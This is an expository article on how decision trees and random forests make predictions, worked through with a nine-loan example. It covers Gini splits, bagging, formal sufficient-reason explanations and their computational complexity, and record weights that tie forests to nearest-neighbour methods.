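# Tracing data through decision trees and visualising random forests to explain their predictions

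## How a tree and a forest turn training records into a prediction

A decision tree passes a record through a series of yes/no tests and predicts from the past records that took the same route. Trees handle classification, where the outcome is a category such as "repaid" or "did not repay", and regression, where it is a number such as a house price. Each test, called a *split*, compares one feature with a threshold, as in "income at most 32.5", and sends the record left or right. The first split is at the root of the tree, further splits are at the nodes below it, and the end nodes are the *leaves*. The splits a record passes through to reach a leaf form its *decision path*. A *random forest* consists of many such trees, often several hundred, which differ because each is grown with some randomness. The forest's prediction is the average or majority vote of the trees' predictions.

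Decision trees and random forests owe much of their present form to the statistician Leo Breiman. In 1984 he and three co-authors published CART (classification and regression trees), the procedure many programs still use to grow trees. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) combined CART with random sampling of records and features, drawing on earlier work by Tin Kam Ho and by Yali Amit and Donald Geman. A person can read a small tree directly, but Breiman described a forest as "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

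### Growing one tree

Nine invented loans are enough to work through the procedure by hand. Each record holds a borrower's income and debt, in thousands, and a label that is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not.

| Record | Income | Debt | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 55 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 7 | 55 | 40 | 1 |
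| 8 | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 80 | 30 | 1 |

A new applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 50, and the lender wants a prediction.

The algorithm starts with all nine records in one node and looks for the split that best separates the repaid loans from the others. To compare splits it needs a measure of how mixed a node is, and CART's measure for classification is *Gini impurity*:

$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

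Here $p_k$ is the share of the node's records that carry label $k$. With two labels the sum reduces to $2p_0p_1$, which is 0 when every record in the node has the same label and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when the labels are evenly split. In *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, Biau and Scornet (2015) interpret Gini impurity as the chance of mislabelling a random record from the node if its label is guessed at random in proportion to the labels there. With two labels, it is also twice the variance of the 0/1 label, so a regression tree that minimises squared error on those labels picks the same splits. The root of the loan data, with five unpaid loans and four repaid, has an impurity of 2 × 5/9 × 4/9 = 0.494.

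A split produces two nodes, and its score is the average of their impurities, weighted by how many records each receives. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a page from the manual of a widely used Python library, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that minimise

$$G = \frac{n^{left}}{n} H^{left} + \frac{n^{right}}{n} H^{right}$$

Any threshold between two neighbouring values of a feature divides the records in the same way, so the algorithm only needs to try the midpoints. In a forest, it may consider only a random selection of the features at each node, and at the root of the first tree that selection is income. The records contain nine distinct incomes, so there are eight thresholds to try.

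| Income threshold | Left: repaid / unpaid | Right: repaid / unpaid | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 0.444 |
| 22.5 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 0.381 |
| 27.5 | 0 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 0.296 |
| **32.5** | **0 / 4** | **4 / 1** | **0.178** |
| 42.5 | 1 / 4 | 3 / 1 | 0.344 |
| 52.5 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 0 | 0.185 |
| 57.5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 0.317 |
| 70 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 0 | 0.417 |

Splitting at 32.5 gives a left node with an impurity of 0 and a right node, with four repaid loans and one unpaid, with an impurity of 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.32. The weighted score is 4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × 0.32 = 0.178. The next-best split, at 52.5, is only slightly worse, with a score of 6/9 × 0.278 = 0.185.

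The left node now holds records 1 to 4, all unpaid, and becomes a leaf. The right node holds records 5 to 9 and is still mixed, so the search starts again there with debt as the feature. The debts in the node are 20, 30, 30, 40 and 70, which gives thresholds of 25 (weighted Gini 0.300), 35 (0.200) and 55 (0). The tree uses 55 because it isolates record 6, the only unpaid loan of the five. Every leaf is now pure and the tree is complete.

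A leaf stores the labels of the training records that reached it, usually as the share in each class. The applicant's income of 45 is above 32.5 and the debt of 50 is below 55, so the decision path ends in the leaf with records 5, 7, 8 and 9. All four repaid, so the tree predicts 1.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each node without looking ahead and never revisits it. Finding the best possible tree is computationally hard. The scikit-learn page notes that the problem is NP-complete under several definitions of "best". But a greedy tree can miss a pattern that takes more than one split to capture, as Liu and Mazumder (2024) show with an example in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*. They scattered 10,000 points over a square and made points whose second feature was between 0.60 and 0.65 positive with probability 0.9. Elsewhere, the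 probability of a positive label rose with the first feature. Capturing the narrow band takes two splits, one at each edge, and neither looks worthwhile by itself, so a greedy tree keeps splitting on the first feature.

A single tree is also unstable, as the loan data show. If the algorithm had been allowed to consider debt as well as income at the root, it would have found a debt split at 45 that ties exactly with the income split. Both score 8/45, or about 0.178, but they give the applicant opposite predictions. Changing one number in one record can break the tie either way. If record 6 had an income of 30 instead of 50, an income split at 32.5 would separate the data perfectly and the applicant would get a 1. If instead record 3 had a debt of 50 rather than 20, a debt split at 45 would separate the data perfectly and the applicant would get a 0.

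### From one tree to a forest

Breiman's remedy was to grow many trees, add randomness to each and combine the results. Before growing a tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training records. In the original version this is a *bootstrap* sample, which takes as many draws as there are records, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. Then, at every node, the algorithm draws a few features at random and searches for the best split among those only. As Ma and Sun (2026) point out in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, all the splits in a tree share one sample of records, while each node gets a fresh sample of features. Unlike CART, the forest algorithm does not prune finished trees back to smaller ones. According to Biau and Scornet, a common setting for classification is to try about √p of the p features at each node (one if there are two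 features) and to grow each tree until its leaves cannot get any smaller.

The loan example has a forest of three trees. Tree 1 is the one above. Tree 2 also uses all nine records, but the feature drawn at its root is debt. The best threshold is 45, which puts records 1, 2, 4 and 6 on the right, all unpaid. On the left, a split on income at 30 separates record 3 from records 5, 7, 8 and 9. Tree 3 uses a sample of five records (1, 3, 6, 7 and 9), and one split on income at 52.5 is enough to sort them.

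| Tree | Records used | Splits | Records in the applicant's leaf | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all nine | income 32.5, then debt 55 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 2 | all nine | debt 45, then income 30 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 9 | income 52.5 | 1, 3, 6 | 0 |

A real forest would sample records in the same way for every tree. This example mixes two methods to keep the arithmetic short, and both have counterparts in practice. Extremely randomized trees, a close relative of the forest, use the whole data set by default. Tree 3 draws records without replacement, a change from Breiman's bootstrap that *Consistency of random forests* (2014) describes as harmless and mathematically convenient.

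The forest's prediction for the applicant is the average of 1, 0 and 0, which is 1/3. Counted as votes, the trees are two to one for "will not repay". Breiman's forest classifies by voting, with one vote per tree, while scikit-learn averages the class shares in the leaves. The two methods agree here because every leaf is pure, but they can differ when leaves are mixed. If three trees give the repaid class shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote is two to one for repayment, but the average is 0.43, below the one half needed to predict it. Anyone explaining a forest's output should first find out whether the software reports the vote or the average.

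A training record is *in-bag* for a tree if it was in the sample used to grow the tree, and *out-of-bag* if it was not. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) give the same definitions in set notation in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*. The chance that a bootstrap sample of m draws from n records includes a given record is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m. With m = n, this is 0.65 for nine records and about 0.63 for large data sets, so each tree leaves out about a third of the data, as Breiman noted. The out-of-bag records can serve as a test set, with no need to set data aside. The forest's error is estimated by predicting each record using only the trees for which it is out-of-bag and counting the mistakes. Because each prediction uses only about a third of the trees, Breiman warned that the estimate tends to be too high unless the forest is large.

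In the loan example, only tree 3 has out-of-bag records: 2, 4, 5 and 8. It classifies 2, 4 and 8 correctly but misclassifies record 5, a borrower who repaid on an income of 35. Four records are far too few to estimate an error rate. All three trees classify their own in-bag records perfectly, but a tree grown until its leaves are pure will nearly always fit its own sample, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it predicts well.

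### Why averaging steadies the prediction

The classical explanation is a short piece of algebra. Suppose each of B trees gives a prediction with variance σ² (how much it would vary over fresh training samples and fresh random draws), and any two trees have correlation γ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by B². There are B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of γσ², which gives the formula that Liu and Mazumder quote from a standard textbook:

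$$\gamma\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\gamma}{B}\sigma^2$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With γ = 0.4, ten trees bring the variance down to 46% of a single tree's and five hundred bring it to 40.1%, but no number of trees can bring it below 40%. Reducing it further requires trees that are less alike, and choosing features at random makes them so. If one feature dominates the data, every tree will split on it first unless the random draw sometimes leaves it out.

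Randomness also makes each tree less accurate, so a forest has to balance the accuracy of its trees against the correlation between them. Breiman expressed this trade-off as an upper bound on a forest's classification error, ρ(1 − s²)/s², where ρ is the average correlation between trees and s is their *strength*, the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the most popular wrong one. The bound is loose, and Breiman offered it as a guide. On sonar data with 60 features, he varied the number of features the algorithm could try at each node from 1 to 50. Strength stopped improving at about four features, correlation kept rising, and the error was lowest with roughly four to eight.

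In his comparisons on 19 data sets, the forest had a lower error than its individual trees every time. On German credit data, with 1,000 records and 24 inputs, the forest's error was 24.4%, against 33.3% for its individual trees. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of using a forest, because its trees are unpruned and restricted to random features. A single tree grown carefully for use on its own would probably have done better than they did.

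Researchers still dispute whether a forest's advantage comes only from lower variance. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) sets out the standard statistical argument: a forest has the same expected prediction as any one of its randomised trees, and hence the same systematic error, or bias, so all of its advantage over them must come from variance. Liu and Mazumder compared a forest with *bagging*, which samples records but lets every node consider every feature. On simulated data with a narrow band like the one above and little noise, the forest had a test error of 0.029, against 0.046 for bagging. Its training error was also lower, which suggests lower bias. I see no real conflict between the two results, because the first compares a forest with its own trees and the second compares it with bagging.

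Averaging trees of the same kind cannot remove their bias. But limiting each node to a random subset of features changes the kind of tree, and a node that cannot use the dominant feature may find the band.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, compared random forests with bagging to find when each does better. In their simulations, choosing features at random almost always lowered variance and raised bias, so the better method depended on which of the two made up more of the error. Forests did better when the data were noisy or the features correlated, and worse when many features were irrelevant. Real features are often correlated, which may explain much of the forest's practical success, though this evidence comes from simulated data.

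A newer line of work asks how far a prediction can move when one training record disappears. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee that holds for any data set and any learning algorithm with bounded output. Let each model train on a random fraction p of the n records, and average enough models. Let δ be the share of records whose removal would shift a given prediction by more than ε. The guarantee covers every pair for which δε² is at least of the order of

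$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 1,000 records and samples of half the data, and ignoring the constant, at most about a tenth of the records could each move a prediction by more than 0.1. With nine records the guarantee is almost useless. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) extends the idea to other disturbances, such as corrupted data, and to other ways of averaging. Ma and Sun give a similar guarantee against the loss of any one feature, which is stronger when each split may consider fewer features. All of these guarantees are about averages, so a forest can satisfy them and still depend heavily on a handful of records for a particular prediction.

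### Boosted trees

A forest averages trees grown independently, whereas *boosted trees* grow one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and their sum is the prediction. For squared error, the algorithm starts from the mean label, which is 4/9 or 0.444 in the loan data, and fits a small tree to the residuals, the differences between the labels and the current prediction. Suppose that tree has a single split, on income at 32.5. The applicant falls on the right, where the average residual is 0.356. The algorithm adds only a fraction of this, called the learning rate, so with a rate of 0.1 the prediction moves from 0.444 to 0.480. It then fits the next tree to the new residuals. According to the scikit-learn guide, boosting generally uses shallow trees that underfit individually, whereas a forest uses deep ones that overfit. The important difference when tracing a prediction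 is that a forest's leaf holds an average of labels, while a boosted tree's leaf holds a correction that makes sense only in light of all the trees before it.

The forest has only three trees, so we can fully trace its prediction of 1/3 for the applicant. To see which splits produced it, we can divide the 1/3 into feature contributions, a part for income and a part for debt. To see which records produced it, we can compute record weights, the share of the prediction that comes from each past loan.

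## The decision path as an explanation

The usual way to explain a tree's prediction is to write its decision path as a rule that joins the condition from each split with "and". For the applicant in tree 1 of the loan example, the rule is "if income is above 32.5 and debt is at most 55, predict repaid". If a path tests one feature several times, the rule needs only the tightest limits, so "income above 20" followed by "income above 32.5" simplifies to "income above 32.5".

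The rule explains the prediction in the sense that it guarantees it. Every record that meets the conditions ends in the same leaf, so tree 1 would give the applicant the same answer with an income of 200 or a debt of 5. The rule guarantees only the tree's prediction, and the borrower may still default. It also doesn't explain why the thresholds are 32.5 and 55. Records that break a condition may still get the same prediction, so some of the conditions may be irrelevant.

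### Conditions that do no work

A decision path can include conditions that the prediction doesn't depend on. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 when a or b is 1, and it tests a first, then tests b only if a is 0. A record with a = 0 and b = 1 has the path "a = 0 and b = 1", although b = 1 alone guarantees the output. The path includes a = 0 only because the tree tests a before b.

The loan trees have the same flaw. Record 6, with an income of 50 and a debt of 70, follows the path "income above 32.5 and debt above 55" in tree 1, which predicts no repayment. But the only leaf in tree 1 that predicts repayment requires a debt of at most 55, so with a debt of 70 the tree predicts no repayment at any income. A borrower given the full path as an explanation might conclude that a lower income would have helped.

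Any useful tree with two classes and two splits on different features has a path with a surplus condition. The two lower leaves have different labels, so one of them must have the same label as the leaf directly under the root, and the root's condition is irrelevant for records in that lower leaf. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an example from a machine-learning textbook, where a two-split tree separates drawings of crosses from drawings of circles and one of its three paths has a surplus condition.

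To say exactly which conditions matter, researchers use the notion of a *sufficient reason*: a smallest set of a record's feature values that fixes the prediction. A set of features S fixes the prediction of a model f for a record x if

$$f(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

where $x_S$ holds the record's own values for the features in S and $z_{\bar S}$ holds any values at all for the others. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, note that the idea first appeared as the "PI-explanation" and that other authors call it an abductive explanation.

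A "smallest" sufficient set can be either *subset-minimal* or *minimum-size*. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings, and a borrower has all three. The set {job, savings} is subset-minimal because neither value alone guarantees approval. The set {guarantor} is minimum-size because no sufficient set has fewer members. The choice of definition greatly affects how hard the search is.

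Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can test every feature when a single condition is enough to explain the prediction. Their proof extends the "a or b" tree to m features, where the output is 1 if any feature is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 settles the prediction and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The path on which only the last feature tested is 1 therefore has m conditions, although the last condition alone guarantees the prediction. Every tree that computes the function correctly has such a path, including the smallest, so a better learning algorithm cannot avoid the redundancy. They also showed that a tree has no redundant paths only if no condition can be removed from any of its rules, which is possible for very few functions.

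They then measured the problem on 67 public data sets, using two programs for growing trees, Interpretable AI and ITI. Interpretable AI is a commercial tool designed to give readable trees, and they limited it to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of its paths contained at least one redundant feature, compared with 46.9% for ITI. The share varied widely between data sets. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the paths were redundant on data about cars, 38% on German credit data and none on handwritten digits. This is probably due in part to the number of classes. A condition can be redundant only if the branch it rules out leads to the same prediction, which happens less often with ten digits. In published examples of trees from algorithms that search for the best possible small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, and in one example a path through five features shrank to two.

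Two of their other figures need more care. The redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of the feature space for the two programs, but that measure counts every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real person has, so it does not give the share of people who would receive an explanation with redundant tests. They also report a path of 40 tests on thyroid data whose reasons averaged 5.6 features. Those data have only 21 features, so the path must test some of them more than once, and part of the reduction comes from merging the repeated tests.

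### Finding a reason in one tree

A simple loop finds a subset-minimal reason for a single tree. It starts with the features on the path and frees one of them, letting it take any value. It then follows every branch of the tree that the remaining conditions allow. If any of these branches leads to a leaf with a different prediction, the feature goes back into the reason; otherwise it stays out. The loop repeats this for each feature, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. With Interpretable AI's trees, Izza and his co-authors needed 0.06 seconds per tree on average to remove the redundancy, compared with 70 seconds to grow the tree.

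The loop works because the record must stay out of every leaf with a different prediction, and one conflicting condition is enough to keep it out of each. For the applicant in tree 1, two leaves predict no repayment. One requires an income of at most 32.5, which conflicts with the applicant's path on income. The other requires an income above 32.5 and a debt above 55, which conflicts only on debt. The explanation therefore needs both features on the path.

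A sufficient reason is thus a set of features that includes at least one conflict for every opposing leaf, which is called a *hitting set*. Trimming a hitting set until no more features can be removed is quick, but the result depends on the order of trimming. In the guarantor example, freeing the guarantor first leads to {job, savings}. Finding the smallest hitting set is a hard problem, so finding a minimum-size reason is also hard, even for one tree.

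### Many paths for one prediction

A forest has as many paths for each record as it has trees. The applicant's three are:

- tree 1: income above 32.5 and debt at most 55, so repaid
- tree 2: debt above 45, so not repaid
- tree 3: income at most 52.5, so not repaid

The applicant satisfies all three rules, but the rules lead to different predictions. Combining their conditions gives a box with income above 32.5 and up to 52.5, and debt above 45 and up to 55. Each tree sends every record in the box to the same leaf, so all these records get the same average of 1/3 and the same majority vote. The box is so narrow that it contains none of the nine training loans. With hundreds of deep trees, such a box can shrink to little more than the record's own values.

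Explaining only the forest's majority vote takes fewer conditions. Trees 2 and 3 form a majority, so if debt is above 45 and income is at most 52.5, the forest predicts no repayment whatever tree 1 predicts. Neither condition is enough by itself. With a debt of 50 and an income of 60, trees 1 and 3 vote for repayment, and with a debt of 40 and an income of 45, trees 1 and 2 do.

This is easy to check by hand with three trees, but harder in larger forests. An opposing outcome in a forest is a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single record could reach. Of the loan forest's 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, nine are possible, and three of those predict repayment. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10^120 combinations, and every known method can require a search that grows exponentially in the worst case.

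Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, established exactly how hard it is to recognise a subset-minimal reason for a forest. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to other questions and to forests with a fixed number of trees. The table lists their results and earlier ones they collected.

| Question about one prediction | One tree | Forest | Forest with a fixed number of trees |
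|---|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values force it? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Are these values a subset-minimal reason? | polynomial | D^P-complete | polynomial |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂^P-complete | NP-hard |
| Can changing at most d features flip it? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For a coNP-complete question, one counterexample proves a "no", but there is no known fast way to confirm a "yes". D^P combines a coNP question with an NP question. Here, the coNP question is whether the values force the prediction, and the NP question is whether dropping any single value breaks that guarantee. Proving the latter takes one counterexample per value. Σ₂^P is harder still, because it involves searching over sets of features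 and answering a coNP question for each candidate set.

The hardness proof turns a logical formula, such as "(a and b and c) or (not a and d and e) or …", into a forest. Each bracket becomes a small tree that votes yes when the bracket is true. The proof then adds enough trees that always vote yes so that a single true bracket gives a yes majority. The forest therefore votes yes for every record exactly when the formula is always true, and checking whether such a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

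Each tree in this construction needs only three splits, so the problem remains hard even when every tree is small. Limiting the number of trees removes the difficulty. If each of k trees has at most m leaves, a program can list all the combinations of leaves in about m^k steps, which is a fixed power of m when k is fixed. Three trees of 1,000 leaves give a billion combinations, while a hundred trees of two leaves give about 10^30. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who care about explanation to prefer fewer, deeper trees. This helps only with very small forests, because the exponent is the number of trees. Ten trees with 64 leaves each already have about 10^18 combinations.

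Weakening the guarantee is another possible way around the problem, but it doesn't always work. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers reasons that need to hold only with a given probability, measured over a data set. Even in this setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal set of features that flips a tree ensemble's prediction when changed, unless P = NP.

### How solvers compute reasons

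These results describe the worst case, but programs often find reasons for real forests in seconds. Most of them translate the forest into logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The translation has a variable for each threshold test and each tree's vote, formulas that tie the votes to the paths, and a counting constraint that requires a majority to vote the other way. The feature values being tested are added as facts. If the resulting formula has no solution, this proves that those values force the prediction, because any solution would be a counterexample.

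To find a subset-minimal reason, the program uses the same loop as for the single tree, but replaces each walk with a solver query. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of queries grows only linearly, while finding a minimum-size reason requires optimisation over hitting sets. For the applicant, two queries are enough. When the program frees income, the solver might return the borrower with an income of 60 and a debt of 50. When it frees debt, the solver might return the one with an income of 45 and a debt of 40, so both features stay in the reason.

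Answer set programming is an alternative in which the programmer writes rules that any valid explanation must obey and a solver lists the sets that obey them. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, compared it with PyXAI, a SAT-based program, on 20 data sets. Their forests had 100 trees of depth at most six, and each explanation had a 100-second limit. PyXAI found a sufficient reason for every forest prediction, while answer set programming found one for 57.7% of them. Answer set programming always found which features to change to flip a prediction, while PyXAI did so in 60.8% of cases.

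Ji and Darwiche instead compile the whole forest once into a logical circuit and use it for every prediction. The circuit sorts the trees' votes, so its middle output is true exactly when at least half of the trees vote yes. For the loan forest, the circuit predicts repayment if income is above 32.5 and debt is at most 45, or if income is above 52.5 and debt is at most 55. For forests of 15 to 100 trees with depth at most four, the basic circuits took 7.11 seconds or less to compile. The largest circuit for a 1,000-tree forest had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds.

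Quickly listing all the reasons for a prediction requires a more restrictive kind of circuit, which is far larger and slower to build. For one forest of 25 trees and 403 nodes, trained on wine data, the circuit for each class had about 2.6 million nodes and took 53 minutes to build. Once the circuits were built, finding every sufficient reason for a prediction took less than a tenth of a second on 13 of the 19 data sets, but averaged 77 seconds on one radar data set.

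All these forests are shallower than the fully grown ones many users train. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who helped develop the solver methods, acknowledge in later work that these methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2022) proposes a substitute that takes less computation, the *majoritary reason*. This is a set of feature values that determines the vote of each tree in a strict majority. It can be checked one tree at a time, which avoids the explosion of combinations. It still guarantees the forest's vote, though it may include a condition that the forest as a whole does not need. In the experiments, subset-minimal sufficient reasons were slightly longer than majoritary ones. This can happen because a solver stops at the first reason it cannot shorten, even if a different, shorter reason exists.

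Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee. Their method discards the trees that disagree with the forest, selects a few of the rest for accuracy and short paths, and merges their conditions. If it selected both trees 2 and 3 for the applicant, it would produce the same rule as the majority argument above. If it kept only tree 2, the explanation would be "debt above 45", but the forest predicts repayment for a borrower with an income of 60 and a debt of 50.

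A formal guarantee also depends on the software being correct. In 2025 Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI. CRIL, the French laboratory that develops the program, has published files with three of their examples, one of which concerns the rule for breaking ties. The success rates in the comparison with answer set programming include all explanations produced in time, whether or not they are correct. The encodings in that comparison also assume majority voting, so the reasons they produce may not hold for software that averages class shares.

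### Whether a minimal reason is a better explanation

Izza and his co-authors concluded that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". This conclusion depends heavily on that definition. They counted features in their experiments and did not involve readers. There are several reasons to think a person might prefer the decision path.

A bare sufficient reason lists the record's exact values. "Income 45 and debt 50" guarantees the applicant's prediction but doesn't show how far either number could move without changing it, whereas a path includes thresholds. The remedy, which Izza and his co-authors recommend for single trees, is to keep the path's intervals and drop only the unnecessary conditions. For forests, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, look for the intervals that cover the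 largest part of the feature space, on the grounds that the broadest explanation is most likely to seem sensible. For the applicant, that explanation is "debt above 45 and income at most 52.5".

A prediction can also have many sufficient reasons, some involving features the tree never tested for that record. Record 4 has an income of 30 and a debt of 60, and tree 1 rejects it on income without testing debt. The debt alone would also force a rejection, so it is an equally valid sufficient reason. In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, the average number of sufficient reasons per prediction ranged from 1 on iris flowers to 761 on the radar data. On German credit data, Takemura and colleagues found an average of 1,392 majority explanations per prediction, each with about 83 threshold conditions, counting only the predictions for which the search finished. Explanations this long are hard to read,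 and there is no logical basis for choosing one over another.

Missing data are another difficulty. If the applicant states a debt of 50 but no income, Tree 1 has no single prediction to give a reason for, but its paths still show which incomes would lead to which outcome. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore argues for path-style conditions. It also objects that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute, but this is not true of a subset-minimal reason for a single tree.

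Trimming is most useful when an unnecessary condition misleads, as in record 6, whose path suggests that an income above 32.5 counted against the borrower. Trimming one tree takes a fraction of a second, so a sensible display would show the whole path and mark the conditions that did not affect the outcome. This would not work for a forest, whose hundreds of paths are too many to show. Anyone explaining a forest's prediction has to choose between a solver's reason, which is guaranteed to hold but may be long and only one of many, and a shorter summary that some records will contradict.

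## The training records a prediction is made of

A decision path gives the conditions behind a prediction, but the predicted value comes from past records. Each tree averages the labels in a leaf and the forest averages its trees, so the forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. Anyone who has the training data can work out how much each past loan contributed to the applicant's 1/3.

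### Record weights

Let $c_{i,t}(x)$ be the number of in-bag copies of training record i in the leaf that a new record x reaches in tree t. The count is 0 if record i sits in another leaf or is out-of-bag, and it can be 2 or more in a bootstrap sample. The tree predicts the average label in the leaf:

$$\hat y_t(x) = \frac{\sum_i c_{i,t}(x)\, y_i}{\sum_j c_{j,t}(x)}$$

The forest averages this over its B trees. Swapping the order of the two sums collects everything that multiplies a given label $y_i$:

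$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \frac{c_{i,t}(x)}{\sum_j c_{j,t}(x)}$$

The *record weight* $w_i(x)$ is record $i$'s in-bag count in the leaf that $x$ reaches, divided by the size of that leaf and averaged over the trees. The weights are never negative, and they sum to 1 because the weights within each tree sum to 1. With several classes, the same weights apply to each class, with records labelled 1 if they belong to the class and 0 otherwise.

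In the loan example, every in-bag record appears once, so each tree divides its unit equally among the loans in the applicant's leaf.

| Records | Repaid | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Record weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/36 each (0.194) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) |
| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 each (0.083) |
| 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 each (0.083) |

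The forest's prediction is the total weight of the four repaid loans, 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. The other 2/3 of the weight is on loans that were not repaid.

The records with the most weight are not the ones a person would pick as most similar to the applicant. The closest loan to the applicant (income 45, debt 50) in income and debt is record 7 (income 55, debt 40), which has a weight of 1/12. Record 1, with an income of 15, has more than twice that weight. Tree 2 puts the applicant in the same leaf as record 1 only because both have debts above 45, and tree 3 does so only because both have incomes of at most 52.5.

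Some of the differences in weight come from random sampling. No tree separates records 1, 2 and 4, yet record 1 has a weight of 7/36 and the others have 1/12 each, because tree 3's sample included record 1 and missed the other two. In a forest of 500 bootstrap trees, the samples include each record about 500 times in total, give or take 22, so most of this variation averages out. It matters more for records with small weights, which may share a leaf with the new record in only a few trees.

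The weights are also calculated with the trees held fixed. The training labels help determine the splits, so deleting a record and retraining can change the prediction by more or less than the record's weight suggests.

### The forest as a nearest-neighbour method

A nearest-neighbour method predicts from the most similar past records, using a measure of similarity chosen beforehand. Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, showed that a random forest is also a nearest-neighbour method, but learns its measure of similarity from the data.

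Lin and Jeon start from the fact that a leaf is a box in the space of features. Any box that holds both the applicant and record 9 (income 80, debt 30) must also hold record 7, because record 7 lies between them on both features. If every leaf holds at most k records, then a record with k or more others between it and the applicant can never share a leaf with the applicant. Lin and Jeon call the remaining candidates *potential nearest neighbours*, and the forest's prediction is a weighted average over them. The labels determine where the splits fall, and so which candidates get most of the weight. The trees rarely split on a feature that matters little to the outcome, so a neighbourhood can stretch a long way along that feature.

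This description applies to forests grown without bootstrapping. Biau and Scornet add that Lin and Jeon's theoretical results assume features spread evenly over a cube and splits that ignore the labels. They also say that the exact weights produced by Breiman's original algorithm are unknown, meaning that nobody has a general formula for predicting them from the distribution of the data. Once a particular forest has been grown, its weights can be computed with simple arithmetic.

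*Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) uses the weights to estimate a whole distribution. An ordinary forest keeps only the average label in each leaf, but Meinshausen's version keeps every label. The estimated chance that an outcome is at most some value is the total weight of the records whose labels are at most that value. A prediction of a salary or a house price can therefore include a range as well as a single figure. Meinshausen proved that the estimate converges on the true distribution as the data grow, under conditions that include a growing number of records in each leaf. The proof holds for any number of trees, so, as Meinshausen acknowledges, it cannot explain why large forests perform much better.

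Other statisticians treat the forest only as a source of weights. *Local Linear Forests* (2018), which also credits this view to a 2004 paper by Torsten Hothorn and colleagues, uses the weights to fit a small linear regression around each new record. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) describes a similar method called Silo. These methods follow a trend within the neighbourhood, so their predictions, unlike an ordinary forest's, do not equal the weighted average of the labels.

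### Where the identity needs care

The identity applies to a forest that averages its trees' predictions. If the software counts votes instead, the weights match the output only when the leaves are pure. In the earlier example, where three trees had repaid shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote goes to repayment even though the repaid records hold only 0.43 of the weight. A lender that showed the weighted records beside the voted answer would seem to contradict itself. A depth limit or a minimum leaf size can cause this mismatch by keeping leaves impure.

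Most software does not store which records ended in which leaf, so a program has to send the training data through the trees again. This also puts out-of-bag records into leaves they did not help to build. Meinshausen's printed formula counts every record in the leaf once and does not mention the bootstrap. Applied literally to tree 3, it would give the applicant's leaf six loans instead of three, including record 5, which was repaid. The tree's output would become 1/6, and the forest's would change from 1/3 to 7/18, or 0.389.

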